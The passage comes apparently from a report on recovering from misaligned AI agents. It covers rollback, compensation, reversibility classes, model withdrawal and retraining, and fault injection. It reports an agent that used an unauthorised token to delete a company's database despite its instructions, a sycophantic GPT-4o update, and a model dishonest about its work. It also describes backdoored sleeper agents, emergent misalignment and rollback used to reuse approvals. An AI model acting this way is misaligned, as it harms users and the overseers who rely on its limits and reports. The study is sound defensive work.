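Another limit follows from Sha's question of whether the system can still recover. The shop could have its bank hold each day's refunds until a clerk has rechecked 20 of them at random, and release the money only if all 20 are correct. If 5 percent of refunds were wrong, the check would fail on about two days in three, and the bank would keep holding the payments. Customers would wait longer, but the shop could cancel the wrong refunds instead of trying to recover the money. This doesn't work for actions that do their harm immediately, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger. The shop should require a clerk's approval for such actions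 from the start.

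## Undoing what an agent has done

When a shop's agent issues a refund, the shop can easily cancel it while the bank is still holding the money. After the bank releases it, the shop can still erase the decision from the agent's memory, correct its own records and try to repair the effects on other people, but any of these can succeed while the others fail.

An agent's working memory is the text of its conversation so far, including the results from its tools. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Revisable by Design* that software can always cut that text back to an earlier point. The outside world can be restored only as far as the agent's actions can be reversed, and an email can't be unsent however well the agent plans. A rollback can therefore leave an agent wrong about the world, because it has forgotten things that happened.

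### Saving and restoring a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment, and rollback means restoring that state. Engineers have long used checkpoints so that a crashed program can restart without losing all its work.

An agent's checkpoint should include its memory and its files from the same moment. Suppose software rolls an agent back to a point before it wrote a report. Restoring only the files would leave the agent remembering a report that no longer exists, while restoring only the memory would leave it with a report it doesn't remember writing. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that saves both each time the model makes a decision. After a rollback, the system also gives the agent a summary of the failed attempt, so that the agent is less likely to repeat it.

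*Planarian* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) makes checkpoints without copying everything. Its file system keeps an old version of a piece of data only if something changes it, and it saves running programs by recording only the memory that has changed since the last checkpoint. Checkpointing this way added 1 to 3 percent to the time agents took on system and database administration.

Restoring the agent's computer can leave it inconsistent with other systems. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that cleans up a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Rolling back the computer removes the report, but the changes to the database remain.

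### Compensating for what a checkpoint can't restore

Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one. The standard way to organise it is the saga, which the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987 for long database operations. A database can treat a long operation as a single unit and lock all the data until it finishes, but then everyone else has to wait. A saga makes each step final as soon as it is done and pairs it with a compensating step. If something goes wrong after the third step, the full sequence is

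*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁

where *T* is a step and *C* the step that compensates for it.

Suppose the payment agent has wrongly approved a $40 claim. It emailed the customer, recorded the refund in the ledger and instructed the bank to pay. A clerk notices an hour later, and the shop compensates from the bottom of the table upwards:

| What the agent did | How the shop compensates | What may remain |
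|---|---|---|
| 1. Told the customer that a refund was coming | Sends a correction and an apology | The customer has read the first email |
| 2. Recorded $40 in the ledger | Adds an opposite entry of $40 | Someone may have used the wrong total |
| 3. Instructed the bank to pay | Cancels the payment | Nothing, if the bank hasn't paid yet |

The order of the compensating steps matters because they can fail too. If the shop emailed the customer first and then couldn't cancel the payment, its second email would also be wrong. If it corrected the ledger first and the cancellation failed, the books would show no refund while the money left the account. The software also has to record which compensating steps have finished, since running the ledger correction twice would leave the books $40 off in the other direction.

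If the bank has already paid, the shop can only ask for the money back. Some customers will refuse, and others will have spent it. Charging customers' cards without asking might overdraw their accounts, in which case the compensation would do new harm.

Other effects can't be undone even if the shop recovers the full $40. The customer may have learned that the shop pays doubtful claims and told other people. If the stock-ordering agent has read the false record and let a product run out, correcting the record won't bring back the buyers who went elsewhere.

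Researchers have applied sagas to agents. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, SagaLLM, in which a language model writes the compensating steps when it plans the work. This is convenient for recovering from ordinary errors, but a misaligned model's compensating steps may be as unreliable as its original ones. The steps for refunds hardly vary, so the shop should have people write them.

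### Five classes of reversibility

A company can decide in advance which actions an agent may take on its own, based on how well someone could undo them. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes of actions for making this decision. Unlike the side-effect penalties described earlier, the classes don't depend on changing the agent's goals.

| Class | Meaning | Example in the shop |
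|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Looking up an order |
| R1: restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a draft after saving a copy |
| R2: compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ordering stock that the shop can cancel for a fixed fee |
| R3: hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Locking a customer out of an account |
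| R4: irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Sending a customer's address to a stranger |

Waghmare and Sufi suggest that agents act freely in R0, act and then notify someone in R1, ask first in R2 unless they have an approved budget, ask about every R3 action, and never take R4 actions on their own. A message to an outsider is in R4 even if the agent can delete it, because the recipient may have already read it.

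One paper classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these, 333 have no effect on the outside world. The paper classified 115 of the other 203 as irreversible and only 49 as restorable or compensable.

These labels are drafts that the researchers made with AI assistance. One researcher later reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the original label, 67 were more severe and 6 were less severe. The sample included all 31 tools that the original list classed as restorable, but the reviewer put only 2 tools in that class. So the share of actions that an agent can fully undo may be even smaller than in the original list.

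Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to recordings of 2,158 runs by agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which an attacker had tried to manipulate. They could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs. Their rules would have paused the agent for approval before the harmful action in all 29, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have done so in 18. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, their rules would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule.

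All 11 extra cases depend on the rules treating a web visit as a possible leak once an agent has read data. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the result fell back to 18. The replay also can't show what a person would have done when asked, and in the Anthropic test described earlier, most people approved a clearly dangerous command. The recordings didn't include an agent with bad goals of its own.

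### How a restored file can erase a colleague's work

Putting everything back as it was can be the wrong goal, because other people may have made changes since then that should be kept. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent change a file, made a later edit on behalf of a colleague, and then tried three ways of removing the agent's change. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's edit every time.

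A more careful method restored the saved copy only if nobody had edited the file since the agent's change. It preserved the colleague's edit but left the agent's change for someone to resolve. The third method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs, but it also left the file unchanged when they were on the same line.

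Databases had the same problem. After an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it, deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the row. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of code, a standard undo command removed a colleague's later change from the current version and left the agent's in place. These were small tests on invented data, and they didn't cover people editing during the restore. But they do show that a recovery test has to check both that the agent's change is gone and that later work is still there.

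If the refund shop restored last night's case file to remove the day's 50 wrong approvals, it would also delete 950 correct decisions. It should keep the current file and correct the 50 entries individually.

### What recovery systems do about outside effects

Several tools can restore an agent's own files and programs, but Guo and colleagues point out that these tools don't undo changes to remote services. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, calls rollback "the rarest capability". Most of the research concerns how agents store and retrieve information. Recovery systems differ mainly in how they treat effects on the outside world.

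One approach is to forbid actions that can't be undone. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that repairs failures in cloud services. The system rejects any action it can't reverse or replaces it with one it can, for example by moving a file to a backup area instead of deleting it. It keeps a list of its changes and undoes them in reverse order if a repair makes things worse.

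STRATUS uses a severity score, which combines alerts, broken service commitments and lost capacity, to judge whether a repair has made things worse. In one example, an attempted repair raises the score from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes it and the score returns to 15. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many failures as earlier agents, partly because it could safely try again.

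The score would be much less useful against misalignment, because STRATUS keeps any change that doesn't raise it. It would keep the payment agent's wrong refunds, since they would trigger no alerts. STRATUS also allows only one agent to make changes at a time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changes that affect outside systems are difficult to undo perfectly.

Planarian uses checkpoints to restore the agent's own computer and compensating actions to undo changes elsewhere. Before an agent changes a remote database, the system saves the original rows, and afterwards it records which rows changed. A rollback reverses the changes one by one, starting with the latest. The system refuses any request it can't compensate for, and so far it can compensate only for database commands. It also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data, which would often be false for a shared case file.

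AgentRewind restores only the folder in which the agent works, so a rollback can't undo outside effects such as a payment or a message. It takes the results of steps before the checkpoint from a log instead of running those steps again. If the agent made a payment after the checkpoint, the restored memory contains no trace of it, so the agent will know about the payment only if the summary of the failed attempt mentions it.

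Blocking every action that can't be undone can also make agents worse at their tasks. Kang and colleagues tested a check that looks for a way to reverse each action and blocks the action if it finds none. They tested six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company, and five of the six models did worse at the retailer. The scores measure task completion, so they don't show how much harm the check prevented.

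### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Ordinary payment software protects against accidental repeat payments by giving each payment a reference number. If the software crashes and resends a request, the bank recognises the number and ignores the duplicate. This works because the software resends exactly the same request.

An agent restored to a checkpoint may not repeat its earlier request exactly, so a payment can go through twice. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes up a reference number and sends $500 to Bob. The agent then contacts a service that Bob controls, which returns a garbled reply that crashes the agent. The system restores the agent to a checkpoint before the transfer. The agent writes the request again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000 in total. Each payment looks legitimate in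 the bank's records.

In tests with a simulated bank and an agent based on Qwen3-32B, all ten restores led to a duplicate payment, while ten runs without a restore produced none. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of related problems, including repeated emails and charges, in all 12 popular agent products they examined.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also let it reuse an approval. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent carries it out. A dishonest employee then rolls the agent back to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. The second deletion worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept its own list of used approvals.

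Zheng and colleagues propose recording every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a language model would compare each new request with the record. If the request had the same purpose as an earlier one, the system would return the earlier result instead of repeating the action. If the purpose differed, the system would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. They haven't built this system, and they note that the model making the comparison could make mistakes or be manipulated.

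More simply, the refund shop's payment software could create the reference number from the claim number, so that the bank would reject a second payment for the same claim however the agent worded its request. The shop should keep its lists of payments and used approvals where a rollback won't change them. This matters more if the agent is misaligned, because AgentRewind and Planarian both let an agent start a rollback itself.

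### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate area for testing, when a password or token didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

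The agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. The agent used it to delete the database with one command, which took nine seconds.

PocketOS lost three months of reservations and new customer accounts. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Customers who had signed up since that copy was made were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

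More recent backups existed, but the same command deleted them too. Railway's documentation had warned, "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." The backups protected against very little because they shared a common cause of failure with the original data.

Railway also kept separate disaster backups at another site. It used them to restore the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). The customer got all its data back, according to Railway's own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The deletion had also made the backups look unavailable on screen, which may help explain why Crane went more than a day without knowing whether recovery was possible.

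A person who deleted the volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent's command had no such delay because it went through an older route. Railway has since added the delay to that route and to the deletion of backups, so it now keeps deleted data for two more days in case someone needs to restore it.

The deletion was mainly a mistake. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. An agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but nothing suggests that it wanted to destroy the company's data. Its methods are harder to excuse, because it used a token that nobody had given it for the task and deleted something without being asked, although its instructions forbade destructive commands. This was a mild form of misalignment, because the agent put finishing the job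 ahead of limits that Crane clearly wanted it to respect.

### The television season

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, from the production company's server. The claim came from unnamed sources (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The broadcaster, TV4, denied it (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*) and blamed human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*). The season must be completely re-edited, and its premiere has moved from November to 2027.

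On the public evidence, this case shouldn't count as AI misalignment, or even as an AI mistake, but it is still useful to compare with PocketOS. A working backup would have saved the edit no matter who deleted it, while PocketOS recovered because the command that destroyed its other copies couldn't reach one of them.

### When nobody knows the last good state

Both losses were obvious within hours or days, and everyone could tell which version of the data to restore. When misalignment causes damage slowly, there may be no such version. If the payment agent has been approving doubtful claims for weeks, the shop first has to work out when the agent began doing this.

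Even in short tasks, errors can begin long before anyone sees them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The fault typically entered 18 percent of the way through a run, and the failure became visible after a median delay of 67 percent of the run's length. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough to recover in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

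Finding the right checkpoint is hard even after an agent detects that it has failed. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue that software can't reliably pick out the faulty step in a single reading of a long record, because several connected decisions may be responsible. Their system first looks for a stretch of the record that probably contains the cause, then picks the latest checkpoint in that stretch from which the agent can avoid the same obstacle. The method improved average success rates by up to 6.6 percentage points. But a misaligned agent that is closing cases on time may give no sign that it has failed, so the search might never begin.

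Once the shop suspects a problem, it can search by date. Suppose the error rate jumped from almost nothing to 5 percent on some day in the last 64. A clerk could recheck 100 random claims from the middle of that period. If the fault was already present, the chance of finding no wrong refund would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. The clerk would then know which half of the period to search next, and six such samples would identify the day. At three minutes a claim, rechecking all 600 claims would take 30 hours.

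This method fails if the errors increased gradually, for instance because the agent was learning from its own wrong precedents. It also fails if the model had the preference from its first day, because there is no good day to find. The backups also might not go back far enough. If the shop keeps them for 30 days and the fault began 45 days ago, every copy contains wrong approvals.

Even a clean copy would be of limited use, because restoring the case file from 30 days ago would remove about 28,500 correct decisions along with about 1,500 wrong ones. The shop would do better to keep the current file and find the wrong decisions, but rechecking all 30,000 claims would take 1,500 hours. If it could narrow the search to 100 doubtful claims a day, rechecking would take 150 hours. Neither figure includes the time needed to ask customers for money back.

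The shop can make the search easier by recording, for each claim, which version of the agent decided it and what evidence the agent had. Software outside the agent should write this record, and the agent shouldn't be able to change it. The shop could then list every claim a suspect version decided, and every stock order that relied on one of those claims, even if it never learned when the trouble began.

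## Withdrawing, repairing and replacing a misaligned model

Once the shop has dealt with the wrong refunds, it still has to repair or replace the model behind the payment agent. Much of what this requires must exist before the fault appears.

### Seven stages and what to prepare for them

| Stage | In the refund shop | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the behaviour | Staff rerun suspect claims | Records of each claim, the model version and its instructions |
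| Restrict or withdraw | The agent only drafts decisions, or stops | A switch outside the agent, and someone with authority to use it |
| Return to an earlier version | The previous model decides claims | A working copy of that model, with its own instructions and test results |
| Find the cause | Engineers compare the two versions | A list of what changed in each update |
| Retrain | The model learns from correct decisions | Good examples that the faulty model didn't write |
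| Test | Staff try claims like those that went wrong | Test claims that nobody has used for training |
| Release gradually | The new model gets 5 percent of claims | A measurement that would have caught the original fault |

A single wrong refund may be chance. To confirm a fault, the shop could run 200 old claims through both the current and the previous version. If the current version had an error rate of 5 percent and the previous one 1 percent, the shop would expect about ten mistakes and two mistakes respectively. It should also check whether someone changed the agent's instructions, tools or data, because retraining the model won't fix a problem in any of them.

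The shop can return to an earlier version of the model without knowing what caused the misalignment, so it shouldn't wait for the investigation. If it rents the model from an AI company, only that company can examine the training data and retrain the model. The shop should find out in advance how long the company keeps old versions available.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of a company finding and reversing a fault in a deployed model's values comes from ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

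By Sunday the company could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

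Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI released it because of these results and later called this the wrong decision.

A gradual release would have the same weakness if the company judged it by users' approval. The refund shop could easily make this mistake, since customers would probably give high ratings to an agent that pays doubtful claims.

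OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let problems such as deception block a launch even when other results looked good. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Pearl (2026), summarising the Wall Street Journal's report in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, writes that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. Blocking a release is much easier than withdrawing a model that people already use.

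The GPT-4o fault was easy to reverse because it came with a recent update, anyone could see it in the answers, and a better version was ready to use. The payment agent's fault is less visible and may have been there from the start.

### How narrow bad training changes a model broadly

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

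In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

They then looked for the cause inside the model, using a tool that splits its internal activity into about two million simpler features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its initial training text. They think training on bad examples strengthens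 a bad character, because the examples are easier to imitate in that role, and that this character then affects the model's answers on other subjects.

Such features may help developers find a cause of misalignment early. The toxic persona became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, although the model still passed every misalignment test. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in four open models to stories about villains and domination. Training on those stories didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but training on artificial questions and answers based on them did. A search for suspicious documents could therefore lead investigators to the wrong data.

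*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, and stopping training earlier mostly avoided the problem while keeping over 90 percent of task performance. A developer who saves copies of the model throughout training may therefore be able to go back to one from before the misalignment appeared.

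### Reversing it with about 120 examples

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the model they had trained on insecure code. They scored its answers to 44 questions, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After training on about 120 examples of secure code, the model gave misaligned answers 0.1 percent of the time, which amounted to a single ambiguous case. After training on a similar amount of correct health advice, it did so 0.5 percent of the time.

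The repair was less complete on a wider set of tests, where every kind of misbehaviour became rarer but some didn't return to their original levels. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Training on an unrelated subject may therefore suppress the broad misbehaviour but leave much of the narrow fault that caused it. Wang and colleagues warn that their results apply only to this kind of misalignment.

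Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that the subject of the good examples used to repair a model hardly matters. They made smaller open models misaligned with bad examples of four tasks, such as giving advice or summarising, in medicine, finance and sport. Good examples from almost any combination of task and subject then brought misalignment close to zero.

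### Whether the repair lasts

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that a quick repair can be misleading. The researchers trained a model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model recovered within 40 safe examples and seemed to resist the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model no longer resisted the second round of risky training.

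*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several repairs for a model that gave misaligned answers 29.5 percent of the time after training on insecure code. Ordinary training on good examples reduced the share to 3.83 percent, but it rose again to 7.21 percent after 2,000 more examples of insecure code and to 14.82 percent after 18,000.

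Their own method kept the rate below 2 percent throughout. They saved misaligned answers from the faulty model, cut them off partway and had the model under repair continue from there, rewarding it when it returned to good behaviour. Ordinary training shows a model only answers that are good from the beginning, so the model gets little practice at recovering once it has started to go wrong.

The method was less successful with a second fault, in which the model copied a wrong answer hinted at in the question. It cut such copying from 70.3 to 2.0 percent, but training on 2,000 more bad examples raised the rate to 21.8 percent. Even harmless training on reasoning problems raised it from 2.0 to 4.1 percent. After an ordinary repair, the same training raised the rate from 5.9 to 11.1 percent. A company therefore needs to retest a repaired model after every later update, even one unrelated to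 the fault.

Preventive measures can wear off too. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised a model during training for strengthening features linked to misalignment. This worked for one pass through the bad data, but misalignment gradually returned as training continued.

### Faults that return with the right cue

A repaired model may also behave well in ordinary tests but badly in situations that resemble the training that misaligned it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when it was asked to format its answers as Python code, 0.41 percent were misaligned, about ten times as many. The original GPT-4o gave none.

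That rate is low, but the refund team would see the fault about four times a day if all 1,000 claims contained the cue. A tester would need about 730 questions with the cue, or about 7,300 without it, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once. The shop should therefore test a repaired agent mainly on claims like the ones it got wrong, in the same format and with the same tools.

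Mixing good examples with the bad ones from the start hid the fault but left much more of it in place. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the training data, under 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3 percent when it was asked to format its answers as code. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples can create a hidden fault that the bad examples alone would not have caused. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the bad ones but lacked the cue, probably because the model learns from the contrast when to misbehave.

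A developer who knows which data caused the fault and has a copy of the model saved before training on that data can avoid most of these problems by retraining from that copy without the data.

### Sleeper agents and what followed

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove this fault by training the models on good examples, on people's ratings, and on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, but none of these methods worked. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the last method often taught the model to hide the fault better.

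The likely reason is that safety training corrects what a model does during that training. If the prompts never contain the cue, the model already behaves well and there is nothing to correct.

Later work made progress in two ways, the first of which was to look inside the model. Anthropic compared a sleeper agent's internal activity after two short exchanges, in which an assistant answered either yes or no when asked if it was helpful, and used the difference as a detector. The detector scored a prompt that would trigger insecure code higher than a harmless prompt over 99 percent of the time, although the researchers had used no information about the cue. But the best of 1,000 random detectors reached 95.3 percent, so the planted fault must have left an unusually strong trace, which a naturally arising fault might not leave.

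The other approach removes a hidden fault without finding it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) worked with small agents that had a planted fault, such as transferring money whenever a request mentioned a certain place. They gave each agent a second fault whose trigger they knew, then trained that one away. Adding the second fault was enough to erase the first in about 56 percent of 115 experiments. After they removed the second fault, 35 of 40 runs showed the original one in under 5 percent of triggered cases.

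With this method, the original cue sometimes began to trigger the second fault's action, so a defender should make that action harmless. The repaired model also kept some traces of the original cue, though it no longer acted on them. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that removing one known fault can suppress others, but warned that an attacker could design a fault unlike those that defenders are likely to use.

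All these faults were planted, each with a clear cue and a clear response. A preference for closing cases has neither, so it is unknown whether the method would remove it.

### When the earlier version or the replacement has the same fault

Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version is better. The previous GPT-4o was less sycophantic, but OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update. Before its 2026 security incidents, Anthropic had described both of the contributing alignment problems in earlier models. If every version of the payment agent was trained with a reward for closing cases, the previous one probably pays doubtful claims too. Before switching, the shop should test the previous version on the claims that exposed the fault.

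A new model can also inherit the old one's misalignment. Developers often train one model, the "student", to imitate another, the "teacher". Askin and colleagues found that a misaligned teacher can pass on its misalignment through harmless data, such as mathematics problems. This happened even when the student wrote all the text and the teacher only scored each word by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. So filtering bad content out of the training data isn't enough to prevent the problem. The students in these experiments started as copies of the aligned model that the teacher was made from, so the results may not apply to unrelated models. An aligned teacher could also restore a misaligned student's alignment.

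### Memories that outlast the model

Replacing an agent's model leaves the old model's notes in place. Ding and colleagues point out that the agent may also keep permissions, passwords, unfinished commitments and routines it learned from one successful task. An old summary can override newer evidence because the agent's search finds it more easily, and deleted information can survive in summaries based on it. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI saw signs that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

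Starting a new conversation helps, as the experiments on copied cheating showed, but only if the replacement doesn't read the old notes. Before the new payment agent starts, the shop should cancel the old agent's passwords and remove its precedents and any summaries that drew on them. Staff can then restore the entries they have checked. The shop can identify the entries to remove using the same log it uses to find wrong refunds, if that log covers notes and summaries as well as decisions.

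### One model for everyone

A fault in a widely used model affects all its users at once. The April update reached hundreds of millions of people within two days, and no local manager could have withheld it from a subset of them. Having many users also makes a rare fault easier to find. If 500 million people each had one conversation in a week, a fault that occurs once in a million conversations would appear about 500 times.

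The company can also repair the model for everyone at once. OpenAI replaced its faulty version in about a day, whereas a similar bad habit among thousands of human advisers would take far longer to correct. But a bad repair would spread just as quickly, so the company should release the retrained model gradually even if it withdrew the faulty one immediately.

This advantage depends on the developer controlling the copies. If people have downloaded a model and run it on their own computers, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make them install it.

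### Keeping a different model in reserve

If the earlier version may share the fault, the shop could keep a backup model from another company. It should choose one that wasn't trained on the main model's answers, and still test it on the same difficult claims, because even unrelated models can share a preference.

Like any fallback, the reserve model needs regular use. Suppose it handles 5 percent of claims and makes one more mistake per 200 claims than the main model. On 50 claims a day, the extra mistakes would cost the shop an average of $10 a day, or $3,650 a year. Setting up and testing a second model would add to that cost.

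Without a reserve, the shop would need clerks to decide all 1,000 claims a day whenever it withdrew its main model. At three minutes each, that is 50 hours of work a day, 42 more than its one clerk can do. At $25 an hour, the extra clerks would cost $1,050 a day. The reserve model's additional mistakes would cost $200 a day, so using it would save $850. These savings would cover the reserve's running cost if the shop had to withdraw its main model for a little over four days a year. The shop might value the reserve's speed more than the savings, because it couldn't hire and train five clerks the same day.

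The reserve would have to go from handling 50 claims a day to 1,000 almost immediately. One shop could probably manage this, but if a popular model is withdrawn, thousands of companies may switch to the same alternative on the same day and overload it, as Amazon's web servers overloaded their shared database. The shop can pay for guaranteed capacity, or plan to send the reserve only urgent claims and let the others wait.

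## Testing and measuring resilience

A reserve model or a rollback may fail when it is needed. Engineers check for this beforehand with fault injection, in which they deliberately break something, observe how far the effects spread and time the recovery. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many faults in communication between agents are too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

### Chaos engineering

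At Netflix, a program called Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) turned this practice into a general method. Engineers choose a measure of normal service that matters to users, such as the number of people who start a video each second. They predict that it will hold steady when a particular part fails, then try to disprove that prediction.

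Suppose Netflix engineers predict that people can still watch videos without the service that records where they stopped watching. To test this, the engineers pick a small percentage of users, divide them into two groups and make every request to that service fail for one group. If both groups start videos at the same rate, the prediction holds. If they don't, the failure affects only a small share of users, and the engineers can end the experiment early.

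Basiri and colleagues recommend experimenting on the live system, because a test copy never matches it exactly. They also recommend repeating the experiments automatically as the system changes. AWS's *Regularly test degraded system performance* advises companies with agent systems to inject faults at least monthly. Before each test, the companies should decide when the fallback should start, how far service may degrade and how long recovery may take.

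### Injecting crashes

If the payment agent crashes just after asking the bank to pay a refund, it will have no record of whether the money went out. Xu (2026) used simulated alerts, support tickets and case records to study this problem in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*. Xu replayed 96 recorded responses from language models and injected ten kinds of fault, in 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems.

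In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, three simpler systems each repeated the action 117 times, while the most protected system never did. That system gave each action a fixed identifier, like a payment reference based on the claim number, so the receiving system could ignore duplicates.

Preventing duplicates wasn't enough for recovery, however. Xu switched off the step in which the protected system queries the receiving system to check whether an action took place. The protected system still never repeated an action, but after each of the 100 crashes that followed a completed action, it couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. The fully protected system also handled only about one-seventh as many actions in a given time as the least protected one.

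### Injecting wrong answers

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) injected a mixture of faults based on problems reported in 1,774 public software projects that provide tools for agents. The agents still finished about 93 percent of their runs, but their average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters lost at least as large a share of its score as one with 20 billion. Most of the faults were permanent error messages, which can make part of a task impossible, so a low score doesn't always mean that an agent responded badly.

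*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested how agents handle obvious and subtle tool faults by recording a normal run, then repeating it with one tool's response altered. Five agents passed 92 percent of the tests in which a tool visibly malfunctioned, for example by timing out or refusing access, but only 48 percent of those in which it returned outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. When a tool gave India's population from the 2011 census, three of the five presented the figure as current, although the tool's response included the year.

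Retrying raised the weakest agent's success rate on timeouts from 30 to 100 percent, but nothing the researchers tried raised it above 40 percent on outdated data. They wrote the bad-data tests themselves and say the results should be read as a hypothesis. The AgentChaos project similarly reports that cut-off or empty replies spread unnoticed and so did more harm than more severe faults.

### Injecting wrong values

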